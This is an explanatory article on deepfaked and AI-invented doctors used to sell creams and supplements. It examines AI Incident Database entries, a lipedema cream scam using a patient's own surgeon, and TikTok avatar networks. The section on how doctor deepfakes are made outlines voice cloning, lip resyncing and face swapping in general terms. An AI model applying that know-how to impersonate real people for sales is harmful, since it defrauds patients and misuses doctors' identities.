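# Deepfake doctors selling skin creams and other health products in the AI Incident Database's February 2026 analysis

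## The February 2026 analysis and its entries on fake doctors

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they never said or did. Sellers of creams, eye drops and food supplements use deepfakes of doctors in advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Some show an impersonated doctor, a real physician whose face, voice or name the makers used without consent. Others show an invented doctor, usually made with an image or video generator.

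On 2 February 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of harms involving AI, published a review of 108 newly added incidents. In a heading, it called deepfake fraud "a default business model". The Guardian reported on the review four days later and included "deepfake doctors promoting skin creams" among its examples. Five entries in the archive could be what that phrase refers to, but only one is identifiably about a cream.

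### From press report to incident number

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation, runs it and says it covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in actual use. In the United States, official registers record plane crashes and fatal road accidents, and the database's organisers argue that intelligent systems need a similar repository. No one has to report a deepfake the way an airline has to report a crash, so the AIID depends on journalists, fact-checkers and anyone else who submits a link.

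When a report arrives, an editor decides whether it concerns an event already in the archive. If it does, the editor attaches it to the existing entry. If not, the event gets the next free number as its incident ID. The editor then writes a title and a short description, chooses a date, and lists who developed the AI system, who deployed it and whom it harmed.

Deciding what counts as one incident is a judgement call, and it affects any count of the results. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1338* (2026) covers fake endorsements in Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina between 2021 and 2025, involving several public figures and at least two firms. Its official date is 24 December 2025 because the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) published an article about the endorsements that day. An editor created the entry on 10 January 2026. Another entry in the same batch concerns one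 woman who spent about $300, and each entry counts as one incident. Under the archive's rule for "variants", a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one belongs under the first entry and gets no number of its own. Yet five scams that used Elon Musk's likeness have separate numbers in the February batch.

The entries are worded cautiously. Deepfakes are "purported", victims "reportedly" lost money, and the list of responsible parties opens with the word "Alleged". The caution is needed because an editor working from a news article can confirm that a journalist reported something, but not necessarily whether AI made the video or who paid for the advertisement. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1341* lists the developers only as "Deepfake technology developers" and the people who ran the advertisement only as "Scammers".

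The editors hedge selectively. In one title, they state without qualification that the BJP, India's governing party, used deepfake videos in the 2020 Delhi election. In the title about a Swedish investment fraud, "purportedly" applies only to the use of AI, not to the loss of 500 million kronor by 5,000 investors. So when the editors write "purported deepfake" in an entry on a fake doctor, they are usually relying on someone else's account of how the video was made, and the phrase does not mean that they doubt the fraud.

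### How a doctor's deepfake is made

People who make deepfakes of real doctors normally start with real footage, such as a lecture or an interview. A voice-cloning program, already trained on many people's speech, copies the doctor's pitch, timbre and accent from a short recording and can then read out any script in that voice. A second program redraws the mouth and lower face, frame by frame, so that the lips match the new words. The eyes, hands and studio can stay as they were, and the result is convincing largely because most of the picture is genuine. EBU Spotlight's *'Deepfake epidemic'* traces a TikTok advertisement for a supposed treatment for high cortisol, a stress hormone, to a real podcast interview with Karan Rajan, a doctor with a large online following. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1397* concerns supplement videos of the British professor David Taylor-Robinson, whose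 makers allegedly altered real footage in the same way and cloned his voice. The voice recording can be very short. In OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Scam Targets Florida Family* (2024), a machine-written summary of news reports, scammers needed 15 seconds of a man's speech from a television appearance to imitate him to his parents. Some deepfakes show doctors who have died. Full Fact's *Revealed*, an inquiry by a British fact-checking charity, cites an investigation by the radio station LBC that found deepfakes of the late Michael Mosley, a television doctor, with links to supplements.

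The other method uses an invented doctor. The maker chooses a ready-made avatar or generates a face from a written description, adds a white coat and a consulting room, and types a script for a synthetic voice to speak. OECD's *Deepfake Doctors Promote Fake Medical Treatments on TikTok* (2025) summarises a finding by the security company ESET of AI-generated avatars posing as doctors on TikTok and Instagram. Media Matters' *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (2025) describes generated women who were doctors in some videos and had other professions in others. An invented doctor is safer for the seller than an impersonated one because no real person will see the advertisement and complain that it uses their face. It also makes the fraud harder to document, because there is no real doctor to contact.

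### The roundup of 2 February 2026

The AIID's review, which the Guardian called a study, is a blog post in a series of roundups that the database has published since 2022. One editor, Daniel Atherton, has written the series since the spring of 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers incidents 1254 to 1361, which entered the archive between the start of November 2025 and the end of January 2026, though one of them dates from 2020. The post has no sampling method and no tally by type of harm. Atherton sorts the entries into themes, cites examples by number, and lists all the titles at the end.

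The first theme is headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Atherton describes a recurring scheme in which a familiar face appears to endorse a product or platform, social networks spread the video, and people who respond are led through steps that end in a transfer of money. Atherton calls deepfakes the front end of an "industrial fraud stack", one part of a chain that also includes targeted advertising and payment, and says operators can cheaply adjust them according to what draws clicks. Later, the post uses the phrase "industrialized plausibility". The theme's two paragraphs cite 18 scams, a sixth of the batch, and an entry on Meta's advertising systems. More scams appear in the full list. These entries amply support the claim that the pattern recurs from Thailand to Guernsey, but "default business model" is an editor's interpretation that the post doesn't support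 with any measurement.

The passage on health is three lines long in substance. Atherton writes that "health-adjacent deception also shows up a lot" and cites four entries. A fifth, on the surgeon in Montenegro, appears only in the list of titles. In the order of their numbers the five are:

- *Incident 1314*: a deepfake of a doctor reportedly drew an 82-year-old woman in Florida into an investment that cost her about $200,000.
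- *Incident 1317*: a deepfake of Elon Musk endorsed a nonexistent "17-hour" cure for diabetes.
- Incident 1338: advertisements on Facebook and Instagram impersonated Vladimir Dobričanin, a surgeon and member of parliament in Montenegro, to sell remedies.
- Incident 1341: an advertisement with a deepfake of an American patient's own physician sold her a cream for lipedema, a chronic and often painful build-up of fat, mostly in the legs and mostly in women.
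- *Incident 1359*: influencers on TikTok, apparently generated with AI and in some videos posing as doctors, promoted wellness products.

Four or five entries out of 108 is hardly "a lot." Only three of them are about fake doctors selling health products, because the doctor in entry 1314 was selling an investment and Elon Musk is not a doctor.

### Where the skin creams came from

In her Guardian article of 6 February, Aisha Down mentions "deepfake doctors promoting skin creams" but does not say which entries she means. Linking the phrase to entry 1341 is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. That entry's title, which mentions a "Lipedema Cream", is the only one of the 108 to contain the word "cream", and the body of Atherton's post does not mention a cream.

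The reports behind the other entries support the same conclusion. Balkan Insight's *Celebrity Endorsement?* (2025), the BIRN article behind entry 1338, mentions eye drops and remedies for rheumatism, constipation, impotence, prostate problems and parasites. Entry 1359 is based on the Media Matters article, which mentions a hair oil, food supplements and a product for bloating. Media Matters says the accounts sold only health and beauty products, which could well have included a face cream, but the article does not mention one. The remaining two entries concern an investment and a diabetes cure.

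The plural "doctors" is easier to defend than the plural "creams". According to the description of incident 1341, the advertisement showed false endorsements by "medical professionals and public figures", including the patient's own physician, so a single advertisement could account for more than one doctor. But it sold only one cream. "Skin cream" is also a loose name for the product, and the Guardian's wording makes the case sound like cosmetics. The cream is rubbed on the skin, but lipedema is a painful disorder of the fat underneath, and someone buying a treatment for it is in a different position from someone buying a moisturiser.

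The article makes a similar slip when it misnames the premier of Western Australia, whose likeness appeared in an investment scam on YouTube. The title of incident 1261 correctly names him as Roger Cook. These slips don't affect the article's main point about fraud, but the phrase about skin creams is a poor guide to what the archive contains. A reader could easily take it to mean a whole class of cosmetics advertisements, when there was only one patient and one product.

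### What the counts can show

According to the Guardian article, researcher Simon Mylius calculated that fraud and manipulation had been the largest category of incidents in 11 of the previous 12 months. In April 2025, Mylius had used the AI Incident Database's blog to present a method for classifying incidents at scale.

Figures like these depend on automatic classification. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, feeds the reports in the AIID to a large language model, which assigns each incident to categories in several schemes. The AIID's pages show the results with the label "Machine-Classified". One scheme has seven broad domains of risk, and a finer one divides these into 24 subdomains, including 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

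MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot test of how well language models label incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports on 10 incidents and classified each incident under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the European Union's AI Act, cause, domain and subdomain. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one set of labels. The team compared the labels from eight language models with that set.

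For the two schemes that run from low to high, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Before their discussion, the two experts had scored only 0.31 against each other on severity, which statisticians conventionally call "fair", and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, which they call "moderate". This gave the models a baseline that was not high. With the original instructions, several models beat it on severity, cause and domain, but four of the eight scored below zero, worse than chance, on the AI Act's risk levels. The team then tried five clarifications to the instructions, and with all five in place Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every scheme. That test used the same 10 incidents that had prompted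 the clarifications, so MIT plans a larger one with some incidents held back. Over three runs on the same material, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

The subdomain classification is the one that matters for Mylius's figure, because it has a separate label for fraud. On that classification, the models that fell short of the human baseline were about ten percentage points below it. That is one incident in a sample of 10, and MIT rightly draws no conclusion from this. The sample contained one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the 10 came from "Malicious Actors & Misuse", the domain that includes fraud, which is too few to show how reliably a model recognises a scam.

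Incident 1317, the Musk video, shows how classification can go wrong. Atherton describes the video as part of "a scam ecosystem", and the February roundup cites it twice under fraud, but the classifier filed it under subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information". This is probably because the entry's only report, from the website opentools.ai, is mostly about a rapper who fell for the video and about the "pitfalls of misinformation". The tracker's scheme allows one label per incident, but a fake cure sold with a fake endorsement should have at least two. MIT suggests that future versions could score every category for relevance instead.

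Incidents 1338 and 1341 are both in the fraud category, and both concern scammers who used a deepfake of a real doctor to advertise a remedy on Facebook. Yet the classifier listed the main cause of the risk as "AI" for the first and "Human" for the second.

The mistake in entry 1317 makes fraud look rarer than it is, so it doesn't weaken the claim that fraud came first in 11 months out of 12. There may be mistakes in the other direction, but nobody has checked enough entries to know. I worry more that people will read "largest" as "most", when the largest of 24 subdomains can be well under half of the total.

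 In Atherton's own grouping of the next batch, scams again came first, with about a fifth of the entries.

### The later roundups

That next batch appears in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026, which covers 109 new incidents, numbers 1362 to 1470. This time the roundup includes a tally, with 22 entries for synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud. A passage on health fraud cites ten of them, for products including weight-loss patches, joint-pain treatments and eye drops for short-sightedness. The supplement videos of David Taylor-Robinson are among the 22 but not the ten, so at least eleven of the entries are health scams. One of the ten involves a "miracle" cream in Albania, but it entered the archive after the Guardian article, so it cannot explain why the article refers to creams in the plural.

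The rise from four entries on health products to eleven in three months is largely a result of where Atherton was looking. Atherton had been running concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Eight of the ten health scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and many of the ten date from 2024. The searches turned up older fraud missing from English-language coverage, so the increase in entries is weak evidence that such fraud was growing in early 2026.

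Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026 also warns, in general terms, that the groupings are editorial and that readers should not take them as measures of how often a harm occurred. Its batch is larger, with 148 incidents, 27 of them in the group for scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure. It has no separate count for health, but judging by their titles, at least two of the 27 are health scams: a supposed joint cure in Kosovo and honey-based supplements sold as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

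Another roundup followed on 6 November 2026, covering the incidents added from August to October. By the middle of that month, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828. Its newest entries included another impersonated doctor, the Slovenian surgeon Erik Brecelj, in a video for a supposed parasite remedy. The Medical Chamber of Slovenia issued a warning about the video, saying that its makers had altered the sound and content of a real recording. The database lists the case as one incident, number 1819, although the chamber wrote that advertisers had misused Brecelj's identity before and that the same had happened to Slovenian doctors many times.

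## The lipedema cream advertised with a patient's own surgeon

Beth Holland, an American woman with lipedema, had swollen, painful legs and could not lose weight. On Facebook she saw an advertisement for a skin cream called Svelta Venastra, which promised to ease her symptoms and help drain retained fluid. Her own doctor, the Los Angeles surgeon David Amron, seemed to be recommending it. Holland thought the cream was his, or at least connected with him, and ordered six bottles for $300.

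Her purchase became incident 1341. The only report attached to it is TODAY's *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake* (2025), the written version of an investigation by the consumer correspondent of NBC's morning programme. Most other information about the advertisement comes from Amron and his clinic, the Roxbury Institute. The clinic issued a press release on 5 December 2025, PR Newswire's *TODAY Show Exposes AI Medical Scams Targeting Lipedema Patients* (2025), and Amron described the scheme in written testimony to the US Senate in July 2026 (Amron, 2026). He is a good witness to the video's content because he saw it and his staff spent days chasing copies of it. He also sells lipedema treatment, a conflict of interest that matters more for his claims about which treatments work.

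The scammers need not have known who Holland's doctor was, and neither TODAY nor Amron suggests that they did. Few doctors are well known for treating lipedema. Amron has treated it for more than thirty years and has a YouTube channel, so anyone looking for a doctor's face to sell a lipedema cream would soon find his. Women who stop to watch an advertisement about lipedema are also the most likely to have consulted him. Amron told the Senate that several of his own patients had bought the cream.

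### The half-hour video

According to the press release, the video lasted 30 minutes and its makers attributed it to a "Dr. Suzanne", who does not exist. They combined AI-generated footage of Karen Herbst, an endocrinologist who leads research at Amron's institute, with clips from Amron's YouTube channel. They also added the logos of CBS, FOX and CNN, and fakes of the television host Oprah Winfrey and the singers Kelly Clarkson and Carnie Wilson. TODAY's article confirms the three celebrities and Amron but does not mention Herbst, "Dr. Suzanne", the logos or the length, so the institute is the main source for those details.

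Half an hour is very long for an advertisement. Most people scrolling through Facebook would leave within seconds, and those who stayed would mostly be women who had lipedema or suspected they did. A long video gives a presenter time to describe the symptoms accurately before mentioning a product. A woman whose doctors have told her for years to eat less may find that description more convincing than any claim about the cream, because she can compare it with her own symptoms. It is unclear whether the whole video played on Facebook or a shorter advertisement there led to it on a landing page.

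It is unclear from the press release whether "Dr. Suzanne" had Herbst's face or was a separate character. More likely, the makers generated a presenter from pictures of Herbst and gave her a new name. In his testimony, Amron described a "fully AI-generated likeness and voice" of Herbst and did not mention "Dr. Suzanne". If the two were the same figure, both the real face and the false name would have helped the seller. Herbst is lead author on the American standard of care for lipedema, published in 2021, and patients who have read about the disease may well recognise her. But a suspicious viewer who searched for "Dr. Suzanne" would not have found Herbst's clinic, where someone could have told her that the video was fake.

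The accounts differ on how much of the footage of Amron was fake. TODAY reported that someone had taken footage of him and the celebrities from the web and "digitally manipulated" it. Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors*, which covers his appearance in the Senate, says scammers combined his YouTube footage with AI-generated versions of his voice and likeness. But in his written testimony, Amron called the clips "actual footage" and mentioned AI only in connection with Herbst and the celebrities. If so, he may not have been deepfaked in the strict sense.

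Real clips would have been enough to mislead viewers. If a surgeon explains on camera why lipedema fat doesn't respond to dieting, and the next shot shows a jar of cream, many viewers will think his explanation supports the cream. Real footage would be especially effective with someone like Holland, because a patient who has met her doctor in person is the most likely to notice small errors in a deepfake's voice or mouth movements.

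The celebrities gave testimonials. A doubtful buyer wants to hear from someone who has used a product, as well as from a doctor who can vouch for the reasoning behind it. Winfrey, Clarkson and Wilson have all talked publicly about their weight, which makes them plausible customers to women whose lipedema is often mistaken for obesity. Scammers had already regularly used Clarkson's and Winfrey's likenesses in this kind of fraud. PolitiFact's *This ad wears thin* examined a 2023 Facebook video that used altered footage of Clarkson to promote diet pills. The fake Clarkson claimed to have discussed the product on the "Today Show", which later investigated the lipedema cream. Advertisements for a "pink salt" slimming supplement used Winfrey's likeness. CBS News reported that fakes connected with the same craze also used the likeness of Rachel Goldman, a Manhattan psychologist who really had appeared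 with Winfrey on her programme *Oprah Daily*.

Many people distrust advertisements on Facebook but assume that a national news channel checks what it broadcasts. A CBS or CNN logo, which can be copied without AI, suggests to them that a journalist has already checked the advertisement's claims.

In the advertisement, as TODAY quotes it, the company said it had tested the cream on "over 11,532 women, with 96% reporting noticeable improvements". Such an exact figure makes it sound as though somebody counted, but the claim leaves out what improved, by how much, over what period and compared with what. Without a comparison group, even an accurate 96% would be weak evidence that the cream works, because people who have paid for a cream and hope it works often feel better for a while.

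A Lipedema Foundation document on treatments lists the measures that the Dutch guidelines on the disease use to follow patients through therapy, including the circumference of the affected limbs, strength, walking capacity, fatigue, quality of life, and pain on a visual scale from none to the worst imaginable. A real trial on more than 11,000 women would have produced results on at least some of these measures, and "noticeable improvements" doesn't correspond to any of them.

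### What lipedema is and how doctors treat it

Two American physicians, Allen and Hines, described lipedema at the Mayo Clinic in 1940. In lipedema, fat builds up symmetrically on both sides of the body. According to StatPearls, a continuing-education reference for doctors, they diagnose it mainly from the patient's history and a physical examination, and can investigate further with ultrasound, MRI or a scan of the lymph vessels.

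Most patients notice the first symptoms in their teens, while the rest of the body is still slender. This helps distinguish lipedema from ordinary weight gain, according to a leaflet from the patients' charity Lipoedema UK (2025). In later stages, lobes of fat can form around the thighs and knees and badly distort the shape of the leg. Some patients also develop secondary lymphedema, swelling caused by fluid that the lymph vessels no longer carry away. The leaflet also lists pain, loss of mobility and social isolation.

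Lipedema has no cure, according to the Lipedema Foundation's *Treating Lipedema*, which lists treatment aims such as managing pain and inflammation, improving lymph flow and keeping patients mobile. StatPearls recommends starting with conservative measures like diet and exercise, then considering surgery, including liposuction and, for some patients, weight-loss operations.

Conservative treatment is hard work. At University Hospital Zurich, treatment to reduce fluid includes manual lymphatic drainage once or twice a week. A medical masseur gently strokes the skin along the lymph channels to push fluid towards them, then puts on a compression bandage to preserve the result. Later the patient changes to compression stockings. She has to keep this up for the rest of her life because otherwise the fluid comes back. The cream was advertised as helping with drainage, in effect offering a $50 bottle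 as a substitute for a routine that takes up hours of a patient's week.

Amron told TODAY that no cream could treat lipedema and that "it really is impossible." As a surgeon who treats the condition, he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives to surgery, though that doesn't make him wrong about creams. His profile on RealSelf, a website for people considering cosmetic procedures, lists lipedema treatment and liposuction as his specialities and gives his consultation fee as $300. An author's biography on the bookselling site BookBaby credits him with more than 12,000 operations. The press release about the scam ends with a description of his institute's branches and services.

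Evidence from people who don't sell operations also suggests that creams don't treat lipedema, though less absolutely. The excess fat lies under the skin, and the standard treatments either move fluid with pressure or remove fat surgically. *True or False?*, from Perea Clinic, which also sells treatments, says anti-cellulite creams fail because lipedema is a disorder of fat, whereas cellulite is a skin problem. Lipedema Help's *Lipedema scams and red flags* says creams cannot penetrate to the affected tissue in meaningful amounts, but the site is anonymous and cites no particular study for this.

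"Impossible" is still too strong if "treat" includes care for the skin or relief of minor symptoms. Doctors have considered skin products as part of wider treatment. *Inclusion of Targeted Skin Products in the Pre-Surgical Treatment Regimen* (Campisi, 2019), published in *Lymphology*, concerns their use in preparing patients with lymphedema or lipedema for surgery. That is very different from selling a cream as a treatment in itself, but it shows that specialists have not ruled out every use of one. Amron's own institute said more narrowly in its press release that no cream or pill can currently "cure" lipedema, which is easier to defend. The claim made for Svelta Venastra is unsupported on either wording, because its seller promised "deep, long-term transformation" and nothing in the medical guidance suggests that anything rubbed on the skin can do that.

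Moneywise's *This woman fell for a deepfake of her doctor, and lost $300* calls surgery "a costly and questionably effective last resort", but cites no source for the doubt about its effectiveness. StatPearls treats liposuction as an option after conservative measures. A patient choosing between lifelong bandaging and an expensive operation has good reason to hope for another treatment, and she doesn't have to be gullible to look at an advertisement that offers one.

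### How many women have the disease

TODAY introduced Holland as one of 17 million women in the United States "diagnosed with" lipedema. The press release, published within days of TODAY's story, gives the same number as an estimate of how many women are "living with" the disease. TODAY's wording can hardly be right, because doctors often miss lipedema. The press release mentions "widespread underdiagnosis", and Lipoedema UK writes that many British patients wait 30 to 40 years for a diagnosis.

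The estimate probably comes from a percentage. On its website, Lipoedema UK cites "some estimates" that lipedema may affect up to 10% of adult women. Warrilow (2025), in *Lipoedema*, a post on the Royal College of Nursing's blog, gives approximately 10% of women worldwide, without the "up to". The United States has roughly 170 million women and girls, and a tenth of that is 17 million. If the estimate came from this calculation, it includes girls, most of whom are too young to have symptoms. A tenth of adult women would be about 13 million, and the true number could be well below that, since 10% is the top of the charity's range.

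Even a few million women with a painful, incurable and poorly recognised disease make a large market for a false cure, and many of them will be searching online because their own doctors have not diagnosed it.

### What happened after the order

Holland received the cream and used it, but it did nothing for her lipedema. She reported the payment to her credit card company as fraud and got her money back. Yoav Keren, whose company BrandShield tracks down counterfeit and fraudulent products for drug makers, warned in TODAY's report that not every victim gets a refund.

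Later accounts make the outcome sound worse than it was. The Moneywise headline says Holland lost $300, and the article leaves out the refund. BrandShield's post about the broadcast, *AI Deepfake Medical Scams Exposed on TODAY Show* (Todoros, 2025), also puts her loss at $300 and calls the treatment "non-existent", although six bottles had reached her house. TODAY did not report any laboratory test, so the bottles' contents are unknown.

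The AI Incident Database likewise records that Holland "reported losing money" and does not mention the refund, even though the one article attached to the entry does. Anyone adding up losses from the archive would therefore count $300 that she got back. Herbst is also missing, both from the entry's list of people harmed and from the AI Incident Database's *David Amron*, a page that lists everyone connected with the case. That omission is easier to understand because TODAY's article doesn't name her, but the institute's press release named her two days after the entry's official date. By Amron's account, Herbst was the doctor whose face and voice the makers generated entirely with AI, so the archive leaves out the clearest example of deepfaking in the case.

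The official date, 3 December 2025, is also late. Amron testified that his office first heard of the scam in the summer of 2025 and that reports had increased significantly by early September. Patients forwarded the video to his staff, some after they had paid. He didn't say how many people bought the cream, and TODAY describes only Holland's purchase, so the total is unknown.

Amron's web developer looked into the company and concluded that it was not a legitimate medical business. He reported every version of the advertisement he could find, and the accounts that had posted them, to Meta, which owns Facebook. He also contacted the websites' domain registrars and the search engines that were sending people to the sites. For eleven days, each time one version came down, another appeared. Amron's team then approached the television networks, hoping publicity would do more than reporting the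 advertisements had, and TODAY covered the story.

TODAY could not reach anyone at the company for comment either. Keren told the programme that many such products can be traced to shell companies in East Asia, but no further. He was speaking about the trade in general, so his remark is not evidence of where Svelta Venastra came from.

Meta told TODAY that the advertisement featuring Winfrey was no longer on Facebook and that the company used facial recognition to find and remove deepfakes of celebrities. Winfrey replied that she "does not sell any product" and that her security team had false advertisements taken down every day. The seller had already replaced deleted versions for eleven days and could presumably do so again. Amron told the Senate in July 2026 that the original video had eventually disappeared but that versions of the scam had since resurfaced. His testimony doesn't include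 dates, links or platform names, so it is hard to say how widely they spread. Lipedema Help also describes deepfake advertisements for lipedema creams as a continuing problem but doesn't identify any.

The most direct warnings about Svelta Venastra came from people involved in the case. Amron's team told patients on its social media accounts that neither he nor Herbst had anything to do with the cream. A warning from the Lipedema Society would not have been independent of Amron, who founded and chairs it. The Lipedema Foundation's advice that no cure exists would have helped a patient who looked it up, but it is general and doesn't cover fake doctors.

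Amron testified at a Senate hearing on fraud against older people, the Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). He argued that older patients are especially vulnerable because they tend to trust their physicians so much. That may be true, but his own case doesn't show it. TODAY does not give Holland's age, and Amron did not state the ages of the buyers he mentioned, who were patients with lipedema, an illness that usually starts in adolescence. Press coverage, such as IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026), reported his testimony alongside that of a woman who had paid $5,400 after hearing her daughter's cloned voice on the telephone. The two frauds have little in common beyond the technology, since the caller relied on panic and a few hours of confusion, while the seller of the cream could let buyers watch for half an hour and think it over.

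The sale of the cream looks much more like other sales of fake remedies. In October 2025 the Cincinnati television station WCPO reported on Suzanne Spangler, who had ordered the pink salt supplement after seeing a fake Winfrey recommend it. She also received six bottles and was charged $314.58. When she tried to return them to the seller's address in Florida, her shipping store told her the address belonged to a car shop. Six bottles for about $300 may simply be a common offer in this market, so the resemblance is not enough to link the two sellers.

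TODAY's investigation found other deepfake advertisements for medical products, including a drinkable version of the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and "diabetic care creams" that came with a fake certificate from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. The article attached to the database entry mentions more than one cream, so it supports the Guardian's plural "skin creams" slightly better than the entry alone does. TODAY did not report whether a doctor, real or invented, appeared in the advertisements for the diabetic creams.

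## Invented doctors selling beauty products on TikTok

On the TikTok account Holistic Health Finds, a woman with long hair changed her life story from one video to the next. In one she was a doctor, in another she used to model for Victoria's Secret, and in a third her husband was a plastic surgeon who earned more than any other in Korea. She recommended batana oil, which comes from the nuts of a Central American palm, and told viewers that it made hair grow and that she used it herself. They could buy it through a link on the account's profile. According to the American media watchdog Media Matters, no research supports the claim about hair growth. Its article of 4 March 2025 is the only report attached to incident 1359. Fast Company Middle East's *Deepfake scammers are hijacking TikTok's wellness craze to sell dubious health products* adds that an account using this character to sell batana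 oil had more than 245,000 followers and 4.1 million likes, and that she had posed as a gynaecologist.

Media Matters ran a reverse image search on her, presumably using a frame from a video. Anyone can run this kind of search for free, and it finds web pages that contain the same picture or a close match. It turned up the same woman, in nearly the same clothes and position, in posts by other creators and brands. Other faces also appeared on more than one account, with claimed identities that changed between accounts. These identities included a doctor and the sister of a stunt double for the actress Zendaya.

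The search is good evidence that the life stories were false, but weaker evidence of how the sellers created the woman. Stolen pictures of a real model would have left similar matches. The sellers could also have rented a ready-made avatar. Companies that supply avatars often build them from footage of paid actors, so there may be a real woman with that face who doesn't know it is being used to sell batana oil. Media Matters concluded that deepfake technology had "almost certainly" generated her. The repeated pose supports this, because an avatar can easily repeat a position exactly, while a person filmed on different days rarely does.

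Many of the network's posts had no doctor and used other stories to sell products. An account called Wellness Welfare sold supplements through slideshows about couples who could not conceive. The first slide showed a husband and wife embracing in a hospital bed, the next ones described a diagnosis of polycystic ovary syndrome, a common cause of infertility, and the last showed the product. Other slideshows sold a remedy for bloating through the beauty routines of glamorous people. Almost everyone in the pictures appeared to be AI-generated, apart from Jennifer Lopez and her stunt double.

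By 10 March, six days after publication, all the accounts in the article were gone. Media Matters wrote that they "appear to have been removed", which leaves open whether TikTok or the operators deleted them. Media Matters did not identify the operators or interview a buyer, so there is no sales figure. It inferred from their shared format and products that the accounts were connected, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since TikTok sellers often copy each other.

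The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 4 March 2025, with a note that the network was active earlier. The entry's title and description refer to influencers and medical claims but never to doctors, so someone searching the archive for fake doctors could easily miss it. The editors also list unknown developers of voice-cloning technology among those allegedly responsible, although the Media Matters article does not mention a cloned voice. Because the woman was invented, she had no voice to clone, and an ordinary synthetic voice would have been enough.

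### Stock photographs and silent doctors

Olivia Little, who wrote the 2025 article, had been reporting on fake medical endorsements on TikTok for almost four years. *TikTok scammers are deceptively editing real users' weight loss videos* (Little, 2021) described accounts that sold a "weight loss coffee" without using AI. Two accounts had the same smiling medical professional as their profile picture, and a reverse image search showed that it was a stock photograph. Others placed a short clip of what appeared to be a doctor nodding and smiling next to before-and-after videos taken from real users, with a shot of the coffee inserted in the middle. Sometimes they flipped the doctor left to right, perhaps to make the copying harder to detect.

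Real doctors soon recognised themselves in advertisements. VICE reported that a seller had spliced a clip of Dana Brems, a foot and ankle surgeon with more than a million TikTok followers, onto an advertisement for a weight-loss drink. She had filmed the clip as a favourable reaction to someone else's video. Brems found eight other doctors whose clips sellers had used to advertise the same product, and posted a video telling TikTok it should be ashamed. One advertisement with a clip of Kunal Sood, a pain specialist, reached 28 million views.

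Brems appeared again two years after the first report, with a different face. Little (2023), in *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products on TikTok*, found split-screen videos that showed a product producing dramatic results in one half and a doctor nodding in approval in the other. The makers had apparently taken videos of popular doctors and put new faces over the real ones. Face-swapping software replaces the face in each frame with another at the same angle but leaves the body and clothes alone, so several of the doctors still wore scrubs embroidered with the names of the real doctors, Brems, Richard J. Brown and Brian Boxer Wachler. The face above Brems's name looked like that of the singer Selena Gomez. Little also noticed flickering around the edges of faces and mismatched shadows.

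Little does not discuss why a seller would steal a doctor's video and then hide the doctor, but one who wanted only someone in a white coat nodding encouragingly had good reason to cover the face, because Brems had shown that the doctors and their followers would complain. These figures fall between impersonated and invented doctors, because their bodies and the names on their clothes were real but their faces belonged to someone else or were made up. They never spoke, so the makers did not have to fake a voice and match the lips to it.

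Together, the videos had well over 10 million views. The evidence for a single network was stronger than in 2025, because all the products came from China, were linked to the same limited liability company and led to one store on TikTok Shop, the app's marketplace, where TikTok takes a share of each sale.

The two products Little saw most often were a tooth whitener and a supposed fat-burning cream. The Guardian's phrase about deepfake doctors promoting skin creams fits this scheme better than it fits almost anything in the February 2026 analysis, but none of the 108 new entries covers the scheme. The article behind incident 1359 briefly mentions the silent doctors in its history of the scam, but does not mention them selling a cream.

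### Invented doctors in 2026

The fake doctors of 2023 only nodded, but more recent ones speak. In October 2026, Summers, of the Australian news agency AAP's fact-checking service, AAP FactCheck, examined Facebook advertisements for a pen that applies antifungal gel to toenails in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*. In one video, a man in a blue medical uniform tells an interviewer that the usual creams and oils are useless and recommends the pen. In others, a woman called "Dr L" answers a question from someone whose pharmacy treatment has failed. The page behind the videos was running more than 200 advertisements on Meta's platforms, and dozens of them featured such medical professionals.

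An anatomical chart on the wall behind the man shows a foot with four toes. Its title reads "ANOTOLMARY FOOT", and the last word changes during the video to "FOOTH" and then "FOOTES". Image generators often make this kind of mistake because they reproduce the look of lettering without reliably spelling the word. Summers also ran the videos through Google's SynthID Detector, which looks for the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. A positive result is strong evidence that somebody used those tools, but they can edit footage as well as generate it, so the result alone cannot rule out a real doctor in altered footage. The chart makes that very unlikely in the man's case. A negative result would have meant little, because videos made with tools that don't add the watermark also test negative.

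The seller claimed thousands of five-star ratings on the review site Trustpilot. Summers found two reviews there, each with one star, and a notice from Trustpilot that the company had been displaying its content incorrectly. He also searched Australia's register of therapeutic goods and could not find the pen. He called it "unapproved" based on that search. Some goods are exempt from registration, but a seller with a legitimate exemption would have little reason to invent its doctors and ratings.

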